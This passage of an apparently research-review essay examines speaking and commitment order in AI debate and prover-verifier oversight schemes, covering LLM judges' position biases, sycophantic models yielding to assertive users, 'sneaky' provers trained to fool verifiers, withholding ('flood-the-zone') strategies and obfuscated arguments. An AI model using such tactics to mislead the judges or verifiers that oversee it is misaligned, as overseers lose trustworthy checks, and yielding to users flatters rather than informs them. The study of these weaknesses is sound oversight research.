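These results cannot show whether the second speaker's advantage made the verdicts worse, because the questions have no correct answers. They also do not show what caused the advantage. Carro and colleagues could not run a swap test, because Bob's arguments respond to Alice's and would make no sense if they came first. They reversed who opened instead, which produced new arguments each time. The debater who spoke last therefore also came last in the transcript, and the judge may have been responding to the extra attack, the last word or the position in the transcript.

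The choice of sides is another possible explanation. The opener always chose its stance, and the other model had to defend the opposite one. The opener first read a description of the judge as, for example, a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice, and often chose a stance to suit this character. But the actual judge did not play the character and had instructions to be objective, so the opener may have picked the side that was harder to defend.

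Reversing which model opens does not solve this problem when both models prefer the same stance, because that stance then opens both debates. The stance clearly mattered, since on average the judge backed the same one in 85.9% of the sequential debates about a scenario. Scenarios where the two models preferred opposite stances would give a cleaner test of speaking order, because each model kept its stance in both debates and only the order changed.

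Because of this earlier result, Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 study. But the direction of the effect is not settled. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges were more accurate when the correct side spoke first.

### Different winners, same accuracy

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debates between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions with known answers. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy and concluded that the second speaker's potential advantage was unimportant.

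This result could occur even if the second speaker has a large advantage. Suppose a researcher runs 200 debates in each format, with Alice defending the correct answer in half of them and Bob in the other half. Bob speaks second in the sequential debates. The numbers below are invented.

| Format | Judge is right when Alice is correct | Judge is right when Bob is correct | Overall accuracy | Bob's win rate |
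|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 50% |
| Sequential | 55 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 70% | 65% |

Speaking second gives Bob 15 extra wins when he is right and 15 extra wins when he is wrong. The judge makes fewer mistakes in the first group and more in the second, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. If *p* is the judge's accuracy when Alice is correct and *q* its accuracy when Bob is correct, then

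accuracy = (*p* + *q*)/2,

Bob's win rate = ½ + (*q* − *p*)/2.

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two numbers, and Bob's win rate depends on their difference, so either can change without the other. Kenton and colleagues placed the correct answer at random and compared the two turn styles by accuracy, so their test could have missed an advantage that changes win rates but not accuracy. Many of their judges similarly favoured one of the two answer positions, more so in debate than in other formats, yet judging each question in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy.

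The two effects may not cancel exactly. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, as the case for debate assumes, the last word should help an honest debater more than a dishonest one, and sequential debate should be somewhat more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found no sign of this.

The replies may have had little influence on their judges. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant benefit from three rounds of debate over one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result for three pairings of newer models in which debate did help the judge. The judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the full debate or only the openings, and the critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement. If later rebuttals rarely change the verdict, the last one is unlikely to matter much, though the chance to make a first reply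 might.

### Debates between people

Debates between people provide evidence about the effect of speaking last that doesn't depend on how well language models argue. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates from debate.org. Each debate had three to five rounds between Pro and Con, and the site's audience had voted on which side argued more convincingly.

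The side that spoke last won the audience vote in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Voters may have been biased toward the last speaker, but the pattern could also have other causes. For example, Con spoke last in about 78% of the debates, so any advantage of arguing against a proposal would look like an advantage of speaking last.

To separate these factors, Liu, Liu and He compiled a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro and Con each spoke last in half of them, and the side that spoke last won the audience vote half the time. A judge that always agreed with the audience would therefore choose the side that spoke last in 50% of the debates, as would a judge that chose at random.

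When the sides were labeled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side that spoke last in 816 of the 1,284 debates for which the study counted a verdict (64%), and GPT-4 did so in 715 of 1,299 (55%). The labels affected the verdicts, but both models favored the last speaker under all four sets of labels, GPT-3.5 in 63% to 67% of debates and GPT-4 in 53% to 55%.

If the voters also favoured whoever spoke last, these figures understate the models' bias, because a concluding side that won only half the votes with that advantage would have had the weaker case more often than not. As in the moral debates, however, the last speaker also came last on the page, so presentation order may partly explain the preference. Both judge models are now old, and the stronger one showed the smaller effect.

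### Giving in to a follow-up

A reply may also be more persuasive because it arrives as a new message in a conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this by presenting the same counterargument in two ways. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning, and the study paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. About half of the original answers were correct, and whenever the original was wrong, the conflicting answer was right.

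In one version, a user sent the conflicting reasoning as a follow-up message and asked the model for its final choice. In the other, the model received the question and both answers in a single message and had to pick the more accurate one. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% when the two answers appeared side by side.

Seven of the eight models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a follow-up, although the overall difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, at 86.0% compared with 56.5%. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, adopted the conflicting answer less often when it came as a follow-up, at 37.6% compared with 46.1%.

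Averaged over the eight models, a correct answer was given up 45% of the time after a follow-up, compared with 31% in the side-by-side version. Wrong answers were also given up more often after a follow-up, 66% of the time compared with 56%. If exactly half of the original answers were correct and the models always chose one of the two answers, accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points, even though the challenger's success rate rose by more than twelve. The additional losses of correct answers and the additional corrections of wrong ones largely cancel, much as they do in the invented debates between Alice and Bob.

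A user's confidence could matter more than their reasons, as models were more likely to yield to a short, assertive message than to a full argument. When the user wrote only that the answer "should be" the other option, the models switched 84.5% of the time. They switched only 24.1% of the time when the user formally asked them to assess the same answer, also without giving reasons.

In this experiment, the model judged a challenge to its own answer rather than a debate between two other parties. The challenger was its user, and models are often sycophantic toward users. A neutral judge reading arguments from Alice and Bob has no answer of its own to abandon. The experiment is closer to a dispute platform that shows its tentative decision to the losing party and invites a response. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model's mistake start a new session and ask the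 model to compare the two answers there.

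## Speaking first, and why experiments disagree

An opening speaker gives up the last word but can gain in other ways. Suppose the builder opens the dispute over the bathroom by claiming $8,000 for finished work. The judge may start from that figure and move too little away from it, a tendency psychologists call *anchoring*. The claim also sets the issues, so the homeowner has to explain what is wrong with the invoice and may have little space left to complain about the builder's delays. Seeing the $8,000 demand may also lead a homeowner who would have offered $3,000 to offer $5,000.

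The builder's figure can anchor a judge even if the homeowner writes without seeing it. The builder can set the issues and shape the reply only if the homeowner reads the builder's statement before writing, so these two effects require sequential turns.

### Primacy and recency in people

Psychologists call an advantage for earlier material *primacy* and an advantage for later material *recency*. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, Miller and Campbell (1959) showed that the same two sides of a case can produce either effect. They gave participants an edited lawsuit over a defective vaporiser, with the plaintiff's material in one block and the defendant's in another. The two blocks came either back to back or a week apart, and participants gave their opinions either right after the second block or a week later.

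Primacy appeared when the blocks came back to back and participants gave their opinions a week later. Recency appeared when the blocks were a week apart and participants gave their opinions immediately after the second. The other two timings produced no clear effect. Forgetting can explain these results. Right after the second block, participants remember it better than a block they encountered a week earlier. When both blocks are a week old, participants have forgotten them about equally, so any advantage of coming first can affect their opinions.

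An LLM judge has both statements in its input when it decides, so forgetting over days cannot affect it in this way. Timing could still matter where a human arbitrator reads the claim when it arrives and the response a week later.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a formula for how people revise a belief as evidence arrives. The belief *S* lies between 0 and 1, and after the *k*th piece of evidence it becomes

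*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*].

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the belief before the new evidence, *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly the person rates that evidence, *R* is the reference point for the rating and *w*ₖ is its weight. When people rate evidence as counting for or against a claim, *R* is 0 and the rating runs from −1 to 1. The weight depends on the current belief:

*w*ₖ = α*S*ₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim,

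*w*ₖ = β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for evidence in its favour.

The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. Under this rule, evidence against a claim lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and supporting evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 on whether the builder is in the right, and α and β are both 1. The builder has a photograph of the old pipe, which the judge rates at 0.5, and the homeowner has a photograph of the new joint, which the judge rates at −0.5. If the builder goes first, the belief rises and then falls:

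0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75,

0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

If the homeowner goes first, it falls and then rises:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

0.25 + (1 − 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.625.

The photographs are equally strong, but the judge ends up favouring whichever side went second. A judge who followed the rules of probability would finish at 0.5 in either order. Evidence that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, and equally strong evidence for the other side divides them by three, returning them to 1:1.

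For two opposite pieces of evidence, each of strength *s*, the gap between the two orders is αβ*s*², whatever the starting belief. The gap is 0.25 in the example, but it would be only 0.01 with weak evidence of strength 0.1. In this model, order therefore matters most when both sides have strong evidence.

More rounds do not remove the effect. If the builder opens and the two sides alternate for three rounds with equally strong evidence, the belief after each of the homeowner's replies is 0.375, 0.344 and 0.336. With further rounds, it approaches one third, so the side that speaks last keeps a limited advantage.

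All this assumes that the judge revises the belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn also considered people who wait until the end and form a single judgment. These people can anchor on the first item and then make one adjustment for everything after it. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this for short series of simple items. With complex items, they expected people to go back to adjusting step by step and so show recency. In long series, they expected a tendency towards primacy because people become less sensitive to new evidence. The model is therefore compatible with either primacy or recency, and applying it to a debate requires knowing how the judge processes the speeches.

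### The prosecutor's first demand

An opening figure can influence the opponent as well as the judge. In German criminal trials, the prosecutor demands a sentence before the defence proposes one. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) found in *The Last Word in Court* that this order can work against the defence, although it seems to favour it. A higher demand from the prosecutor led defence lawyers to propose higher sentences. It also led judges to impose longer ones, partly because the defence's proposal had risen.

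In a hypothetical case that separates the two routes, a judge always imposes the average of the two proposals. The prosecutor demands 36 months, and the defence would have proposed 12 if it had spoken first. Those proposals would produce a sentence of 24 months. If hearing the demand leads the defence to propose 18 months instead, the sentence becomes 27. The three additional months come entirely from the prosecutor's influence on the defence.

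Most AI debaters have no such figure to concede, because the experimenter assigns each of them one of two answers. Disputes over money do involve such figures, and language models are susceptible to anchoring. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues in which the first offer anchored simulated price negotiations between LLM agents. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less susceptible.

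### Four detective stories and 369 judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study from Brown University, tested 369 human judges with four short detective stories whose solutions were known. In each debate, one LLM debater accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns, giving three speeches each to set the scene, make their accusations and give rebuttals. Each judge read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the side that seemed to be accusing the real culprit.

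The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and unnecessary length, so 297 participants read a debate in which one side used such a trick. The other 72 read a version without one. In both groups, participants judged correctly much more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first.

| Debates | Judges right, culprit's accuser first | Judges right, culprit's accuser second |
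|---|---|---|
| All | 63% of 179 | 41% of 190 |
| Plain versions only | 75% of 32 | 32% of 40 |

Across all the debates, the debater who spoke first won about 61% of verdicts. This advantage also affected the tests of rhetoric, where judges sided with the debater using a trick 67% of the time when that debater spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

These figures do not show that speaking first caused the advantage. In two stories the culprit's accuser always spoke first, and in the other two it always spoke second. The researchers never ran the same story in both orders. If the case against the culprit happened to be more convincing in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, judges would have done better on those stories even if order had no effect.

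The test for the overall difference gave *p* < 0.001, but it treated the 369 judges as independent observations. The researchers fixed the speaking order once for each of the four stories, so the more relevant sample size is four. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the study analysed, the opener was clearly ahead in three stories and about level in the fourth. If each opener had an even chance of getting the more persuasive case, at least three of the four would come out ahead 31% of the time (5/16).

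Two other sets of judgments from the same study help test whether story difficulty explains the result. The stories came from a website where readers of the full text vote on each suspect. The third column below shows what share of these readers' guilty votes for the two accused suspects went to the culprit. Six LLMs also judged all 68 debates while the researchers were preparing the experiment. The human verdicts come from the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

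| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Human judges right | LLM judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |

The readers' votes count against the simplest version of the difficulty explanation. Each order had one story that readers found easy and one they found hard. Readers found the trophy story the easiest of the four, but human judges did little better than chance on it when the culprit's accuser spoke second. Readers found the necklace story the hardest, but two thirds of the judges were right about it when the culprit's accuser spoke first. Difficulty could still be responsible, because the debates contained only selected facts, and a story that is clear in full can be confusing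 when debated.

The LLMs showed the opposite pattern from the people. They were right in 87 of 204 verdicts (43%) when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and in 129 of 204 (63%) when that debater spoke second. If the two debates in which that debater spoke first had contained better arguments for the truth, the LLMs should have done better on them too. People and models may favor opposite speaking positions, or they may respond to different features of these four cases.

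The LLM verdicts are harder to interpret because the researchers used the same models to screen the debates, keeping a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the side using the trick and none away from it. They did not screen the four plain debates this way. In those, the LLMs were right 5 times out of 12 when the culprit's accuser opened and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second. The difference is in the same direction, but it is based on very few verdicts.

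If the opener's advantage with human judges is real, it probably came from how they read the debate. A plan written in advance set the points and evidence for each speech, so the opener could do little to change the other side's case. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, and one of the rhetorical tricks was meant to exploit it by having a debater keep returning to the facts from the opening. That trick moved verdicts an estimated 9.2 percentage points towards the side using it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the experiment could not confirm an effect.

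Earlier research on people does not clearly predict the result. Participants read all the speeches in one sitting and decided immediately, and Miller and Campbell found no clear order effect with that timing. Hogarth and Einhorn's model allows primacy when people give a single verdict at the end, but it predicts recency for complex items, and speeches of a hundred words or more may count as complex.

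### Debaters who can change their minds

Models trying to agree on an answer can influence one another in a way that opposing advocates cannot. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in academic subjects. Each model spoke once per round for four rounds and was told to consider the others' reasoning and give an updated answer. A majority vote on the final answers decided the team's answer.

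The stronger model spoke either before both weaker ones or after both. Ten pairings of models answered the same questions in each order, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference between the orders, although it might in the detective debates.

To measure influence, Xu, Hooi and Qiao first recorded what each model answered on its own. They then looked only at questions where the two kinds of model had disagreed and the team ended up with one of their two answers:

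influence = questions where the strong model's answer prevailed / questions where either side's answer prevailed.

The two sides' influence always adds up to 100%. The measure excludes questions on which they agreed from the start or the team settled on a third answer, leaving about 45% of questions.

| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 79.84% | 58.83% |
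| Team accuracy | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Of 100 typical questions, about 45 would count towards the measure. The strong model's answer would prevail in about 36 of them if it spoke first and about 26 if it spoke last. Those nine or ten changed outcomes would add only about two correct answers, because the strong model is sometimes wrong when the weaker ones are right, and sometimes they are all wrong. An influence score can therefore overstate how much a bad order reduces accuracy. In both orders, the team was more accurate than the strong model alone, which scored 62.32%.

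One of the questions asks what engineers use to select the dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel or gear to a shaft. When asked alone, the strong model correctly answered the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two weaker models that had both chosen the thickness of the key, it adopted their answer in its first turn. No model proposed the correct answer during the discussion, and all three kept the wrong one to the end.

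A strong model that speaks last may lose influence because it speaks late, because it is outnumbered by two models that have usually just agreed with each other, or both. Placing it between the two weaker models would help separate these explanations, but Xu, Hooi and Qiao tested it only in first and last place. They found that the order effect on influence shrank as the gap in ability grew, by about 0.4 percentage points for each additional point of difference in solo accuracy. The effect on team accuracy did not change significantly with the gap.

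An advocate with an assigned side cannot give up its answer in this way. If Alice must defend one answer and Bob the other, Alice's opening may affect what Bob writes, but Bob will still argue against her, and a separate judge decides. In the cooperating teams, the same models argue, listen and vote, so an opener who persuades the next speaker gains another model that will argue and vote for its answer.

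Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold removed the separate judge but kept the assigned sides. Two LLM agents took opposite positions on topics such as free museums or a ban on gambling, and each tried to convince the other until they agreed. With all three models tested, the agent that spoke first won more often, whether it argued for or against the proposal.

| Model playing both agents | Win rate when arguing for and starting | Win rate when arguing against and starting |
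|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral (24B) | 58% | 62% |

The starter won from both sides, so a built-in preference for one side cannot explain the result. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the first argument anchors the agent that responds, or that models trained to please people are too ready to agree, but they did not test either explanation. Readiness to agree would not obviously help the starter by itself, since both agents came from the same model and should be equally inclined to give in. The responder might give in more often because it has to react to an existing argument in its first turn.

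### Later positions and fading effects

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also studied cooperating models but found that later positions carried more weight. The models took their turns simultaneously. In the main comparison, ten copies of a model answered a question independently, then received one another's answers in a set order and updated their own. The paper therefore varied the order in which answers were presented, whereas Xu, Hooi and Qiao varied the order in which models spoke.

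Zhang and colleagues compared the standard order with one that put the correct answers last. With the correct answers last, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 41.2% to 64.0% on logic puzzles and from 25.2% to 48.0% on questions about geometric shapes. GPT-4o mini improved only from 87.2% to 90.4% on the logic puzzles. On 500 mathematics problems, no model gained more than 6.6 points. This arrangement requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used directly on real questions, but it shows how strongly some models respond to the end of a list.

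In a further test, wrong answers also benefited from late positions. Zhang and colleagues placed 40 correct viewpoints at the start of the list and gradually added incorrect ones after them. About 20 incorrect viewpoints were enough to change the outcome half the time. They used only a few questions, which they had chosen because the model gave both right and wrong answers to them.

In longer political debates, the effect of speaking order faded. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent discuss political questions. Each agent gave an opening statement, debated for ten rounds and gave a closing statement. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7 for its agreement with a position on the topic. The researchers tried all six possible speaking orders.

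Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. The effect appeared mainly at the start, when all three agents leaned further right if the Republican had opened and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing statements, attitudes were generally similar whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. Bandaru and colleagues had the neutral agent open their later debates to limit the early influence.

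A study would have found an opener's advantage if it had looked only at the first rounds, but probably not if it had looked only at the closing statements. These debates had no winner, but if a judge had read the full transcripts, the opener's early advantage might have influenced the verdict even though it had faded by the closing statements.

### What differed between the experiments

The table compares these results with two others from Carro and colleagues. The second speaker usually won in their 2025 moral debates, while three small judges in their 2026 science debates favoured the side that appeared first on the page.

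| Setting | Turns | Who decided | What the study measured | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective debates | Sequential, three speeches each | People | Correct verdicts | First |
| The same detective debates | Sequential, three speeches each | Six LLMs | Correct verdicts | Second |
| Moral debates | Sequential, three speeches each | One LLM | Wins | Second |
| Science debates | Simultaneous, three speeches each | Three small LLMs | Correct verdicts | First on the page |
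| Teams of three models | Sequential, four rounds | The debaters, by vote | Whose answer prevailed | First |
| Two models persuading each other | Sequential, until agreement | The debaters | Wins | First |
| Ten models sharing finished answers | Simultaneous, one round | The debaters | Correct answers | Last on the list |
| Political debates | Sequential, ten rounds plus opening and closing | Nobody | Attitude scores | First early on, then neither |

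The sequential experiments differ most clearly in whether speakers could change their minds. In the teams of three and the persuasion contests, the first speaker could win over the next and had the advantage. In the moral debates, advocates had to keep their sides, and the LLM judge favoured the second speaker. It is plausible that this difference explains the conflicting results, but that is untested, because the experiments also used different models and questions. A direct test would give the same models the same questions twice, once free to change their answers and once with fixed sides and a separate judge.

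Researchers have better evidence that speaking order and presentation order can have opposite effects. Xu, Hooi and Qiao changed the speaking order while keeping the models and questions the same, and found that the first speaker had an advantage. Zhang and colleagues rearranged finished answers and found that the later ones had an advantage. Each experiment establishes an effect in its own setting, but nobody has combined the two in one design, so the choice of models or the size of the groups may account for part of the contrast. Simultaneous turns do not always favour later positions, since the small judges in the science debates strongly favoured the first side.

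The type of judge probably also matters. Swap tests show that different LLMs can prefer opposite positions. The detective debates suggest a similar difference between people and LLMs, but they used only four stories and had no reversed versions, which is not enough to establish whether people generally favour the opener.

The evidence on the number of rounds is weaker. The opener's influence faded over the long political debates but survived four rounds in the teams of three. More rounds might not have helped those teams, since agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by the fourth round in Xu, Hooi and Qiao's pilot test on 50 questions. A team that has converged on the opener's answer has little reason to reconsider it, whereas the political agents had lasting identities to pull them back towards their original views. No experiment has varied both the number of rounds and the agents'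 commitment to their views.

The experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things, since speaking order can change who wins much more than it changes accuracy. If Xu, Hooi and Qiao had measured only accuracy, and on fewer questions, they could easily have concluded that order made no difference.

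## Who must commit to a strategy first

A party can speak second and still commit first, as the homeowner did by making a binding offer of $5,000 before the builder had written anything. In AI oversight, a model commits when its developers stop training it, because its strategy is then fixed while other models can adapt to it.

### Leaders and followers

Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. A *leader* chooses a strategy and cannot change it, and a *follower* observes that strategy and picks the best reply. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower's strategy is the best reply to the leader's, and the leader could not do better by choosing another strategy and facing the follower's reply to that one. When both players choose at the same time, the usual concept is *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

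Committing to a strategy first helps in some games and hurts in others. Suppose the builder and the homeowner negotiate before a costly hearing, and each can hold firm or give way. Each cell of the table lists the builder's payoff first, then the homeowner's. The payoffs are invented.

| | Homeowner holds firm | Homeowner gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds firm | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Builder gives way | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

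If the builder commits first to holding firm, the homeowner gets 1 by giving way and 0 by holding firm, so the homeowner gives way and the builder gets 3. If the homeowner commits first, the homeowner gets 3 instead, so each would like to commit first.

Now suppose the builder can pad either the labour or the materials on the invoice, and the homeowner has time to check only one.

| | Homeowner checks labour | Homeowner checks materials |
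|---|---|---|
| Builder pads labour | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Builder pads materials | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Here, whoever commits to a definite choice loses. If the homeowner announces that they will check the labour, the builder pads the materials. The homeowner can avoid this by committing to a coin toss, because the builder then knows the odds but not the result. Both then have an expected payoff of 0.

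### A prover and a verifier

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied commitment order in a game about a yes-or-no question. A powerful but untrusted *prover* sends a message to a weaker but trusted *verifier*, who then answers the question. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth. Their goals therefore agree when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

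A good method of checking has two properties:

- *Completeness*: when the right answer is yes, the prover can always convince the verifier.
- *Soundness*: when the right answer is no, no prover can trick the verifier into saying yes.

Anil and colleagues prove their first theorem with a game that has two possible inputs and three possible messages. A plumbing dispute can have the same structure. Half of a builder's joints leak, and the builder wants the judge to believe that each one is dry. The builder can adopt a policy of photographing every joint or none, so for each joint the judge sees a photograph of a dry joint, a photograph of a leaking joint or no photograph. The rule "accept only a photograph of a dry joint" is complete and sound if the builder photographs every joint.

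The judge gives a probability *p* that the joint is dry. The builder's loss is −log₂ *p*, which would be 0 if the judge were certain the joint is dry and grows as *p* falls. In this example, *p* stays between 1% and 99% to keep the loss finite. The table shows the builder's average loss.

| | Builder photographs every joint | Builder photographs none |
|---|---|---|
| Builder commits first | 3.33 | 1.00 |
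| Judge commits first to accepting only photographs of dry joints | 3.33 | 6.64 |

If the builder photographs everything, the judge gives 99% to the dry joints and 1% to the leaking ones, and the builder's average loss is 3.33 in either order. The order matters when the builder withholds photographs. If the builder commits to withholding first, the judge has no evidence and can only answer 50%, so the builder's loss is 1. If the judge commits first, the judge gives 1% to any joint without a photograph, and withholding becomes worse for the builder than photographing everything.

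### Which orders lead to sound checking

By the first theorem, when the prover commits first, reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. The builder's choice in the first row of the table illustrates both points. Photographing everything, combined with the strict rule, is complete and sound, but it is not an equilibrium because the builder would rather withhold. Withholding is an equilibrium, but it leaves the judge guessing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

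This result depends on the builder's loss function. The judge's probability averages 50% under both policies, so a builder who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them. Logarithmic loss penalizes near-certain rejection so heavily that the builder prefers to keep the judge in doubt about every joint.

The second theorem covers games in which the verifier commits first and learns the particular problem only afterwards. In these games, being an equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a protocol to be complete and sound. It is necessary because neither player has a reason to leave a complete and sound protocol, since the verifier makes no mistakes and the prover already wins every case it can win. It is sufficient because a verifier whose rule sometimes fails could do better by committing to a complete and sound rule. The prover would then respond with genuine proofs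 and the mistakes would disappear, so a rule that sometimes fails cannot be part of an equilibrium. The argument assumes that the verifier has a perfect rule available.

The timing of the problem matters because a judge who already knows that a particular joint is dry could commit to "accept everything", which would give the right answer for that joint but be useless for the next one. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which fall into four groups.

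| Order of commitment | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before seeing the problem (two orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, before seeing the problem | Yes | No | The players may fail to coordinate |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem | No | No | The prover withholds information |
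| Verifier chooses after seeing the problem (four orders) | No | No | The verifier needs no general rule |

If the players commit to their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck in a situation that neither can improve alone. If the judge ignores photographs, the builder gains nothing by taking them, and if the builder never takes any, the judge gains nothing by learning to read them.

Training can still escape this trap. Anil and colleagues analysed a version in which the prover can change its policy gradually. Suppose the builder has 100 dry joints and 100 leaking ones, and photographs 50 of the dry ones. Of the 150 joints without photographs, 50 are dry, so the judge gives each a 33% probability of being dry. A builder who treats that figure as fixed will photograph another dry joint, because the photograph raises that joint's probability from 33% to almost 100%. Once 90 dry joints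 have photographs, the probability for a joint without one falls to 9%, which strengthens the incentive. The process ends when every dry joint has a photograph.

A builder who anticipates the judge's reaction moves towards taking no photographs, because each new one makes all the unphotographed joints look worse. The judge adapts fully to the builder's policy whether or not the builder anticipates it, but anticipating it changes the outcome and is what makes a player a leader.

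### Judges that make mistakes

A perfect rule is a lot to assume. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, allowed for errors and showed that the result for a verifier that commits first no longer holds. They call a protocol valid if its two error rates add up to less than 1:

rate of rejecting true claims + rate of accepting false claims < 1,

where each rate is for the hardest claim of its kind. A judge who ignores the evidence and accepts claims at random always scores exactly 1, so a valid protocol has to do better than that.

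An invented example shows how a leader can prefer an invalid rule. Suppose 95% of claims are true. A judge who accepts everything is wrong only 5% of the time, but the two error rates are 0 and 1. Another rule rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 40% of false ones. Its rates add up to only 0.5, but it makes more mistakes overall:

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 11.5%.

A judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would commit to accepting everything.

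Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link by scoring the verifier on its worst-case performance instead of its average, and letting the two players exchange several messages. In this game, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The approximation is loose enough to include every valid protocol, even those with substantial error rates.

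They also had GPT-4o argue about whether Python programs contained a bug, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as verifier. Training the two models together with their protocol improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. This comparison probably overstates the protocol's benefit, because a later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate too.

### Training in alternating rounds

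Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, turned the game into a training method for language models at OpenAI. The prover wrote solutions to school mathematics problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did. Each round had two phases:

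1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained in both roles against this verifier, which no longer changed.

Kirchner and colleagues then reset both models to their starting weights and added the new solutions to the verifier's training examples for the next round. They prove that the ideal version of their game has a complete and sound solution exactly when it has an equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

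The verifiers became harder to fool in later rounds, when three kinds of attack generally needed more training steps to succeed. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. With a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until the fourth round.

Although the training involved only models, human contractors with 45 seconds per problem also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds progressed. But making the solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a prover trained only to be correct solved about 80% of the problems, while the checkable one solved about 60%. Researchers call this gap the *legibility tax*.

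Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. They then use a translator to rewrite each solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier is still the leader in their theorem, but the equilibrium now guarantees a translation that keeps the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

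On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation preserved accuracy. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3%, but Kim and Lee suggest that another main cause of this low score could be that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so they have not shown that their method helps human readers as much as the earlier one did.

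### A debate in which the prover leads

Commitment order also matters between two debaters. In some debates, Alice splits a complicated claim into smaller ones and Bob has to find the flaw. A dishonest Alice can split the claim so that Bob cannot find it. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test can show that it isn't, but finding a factor may be infeasible. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

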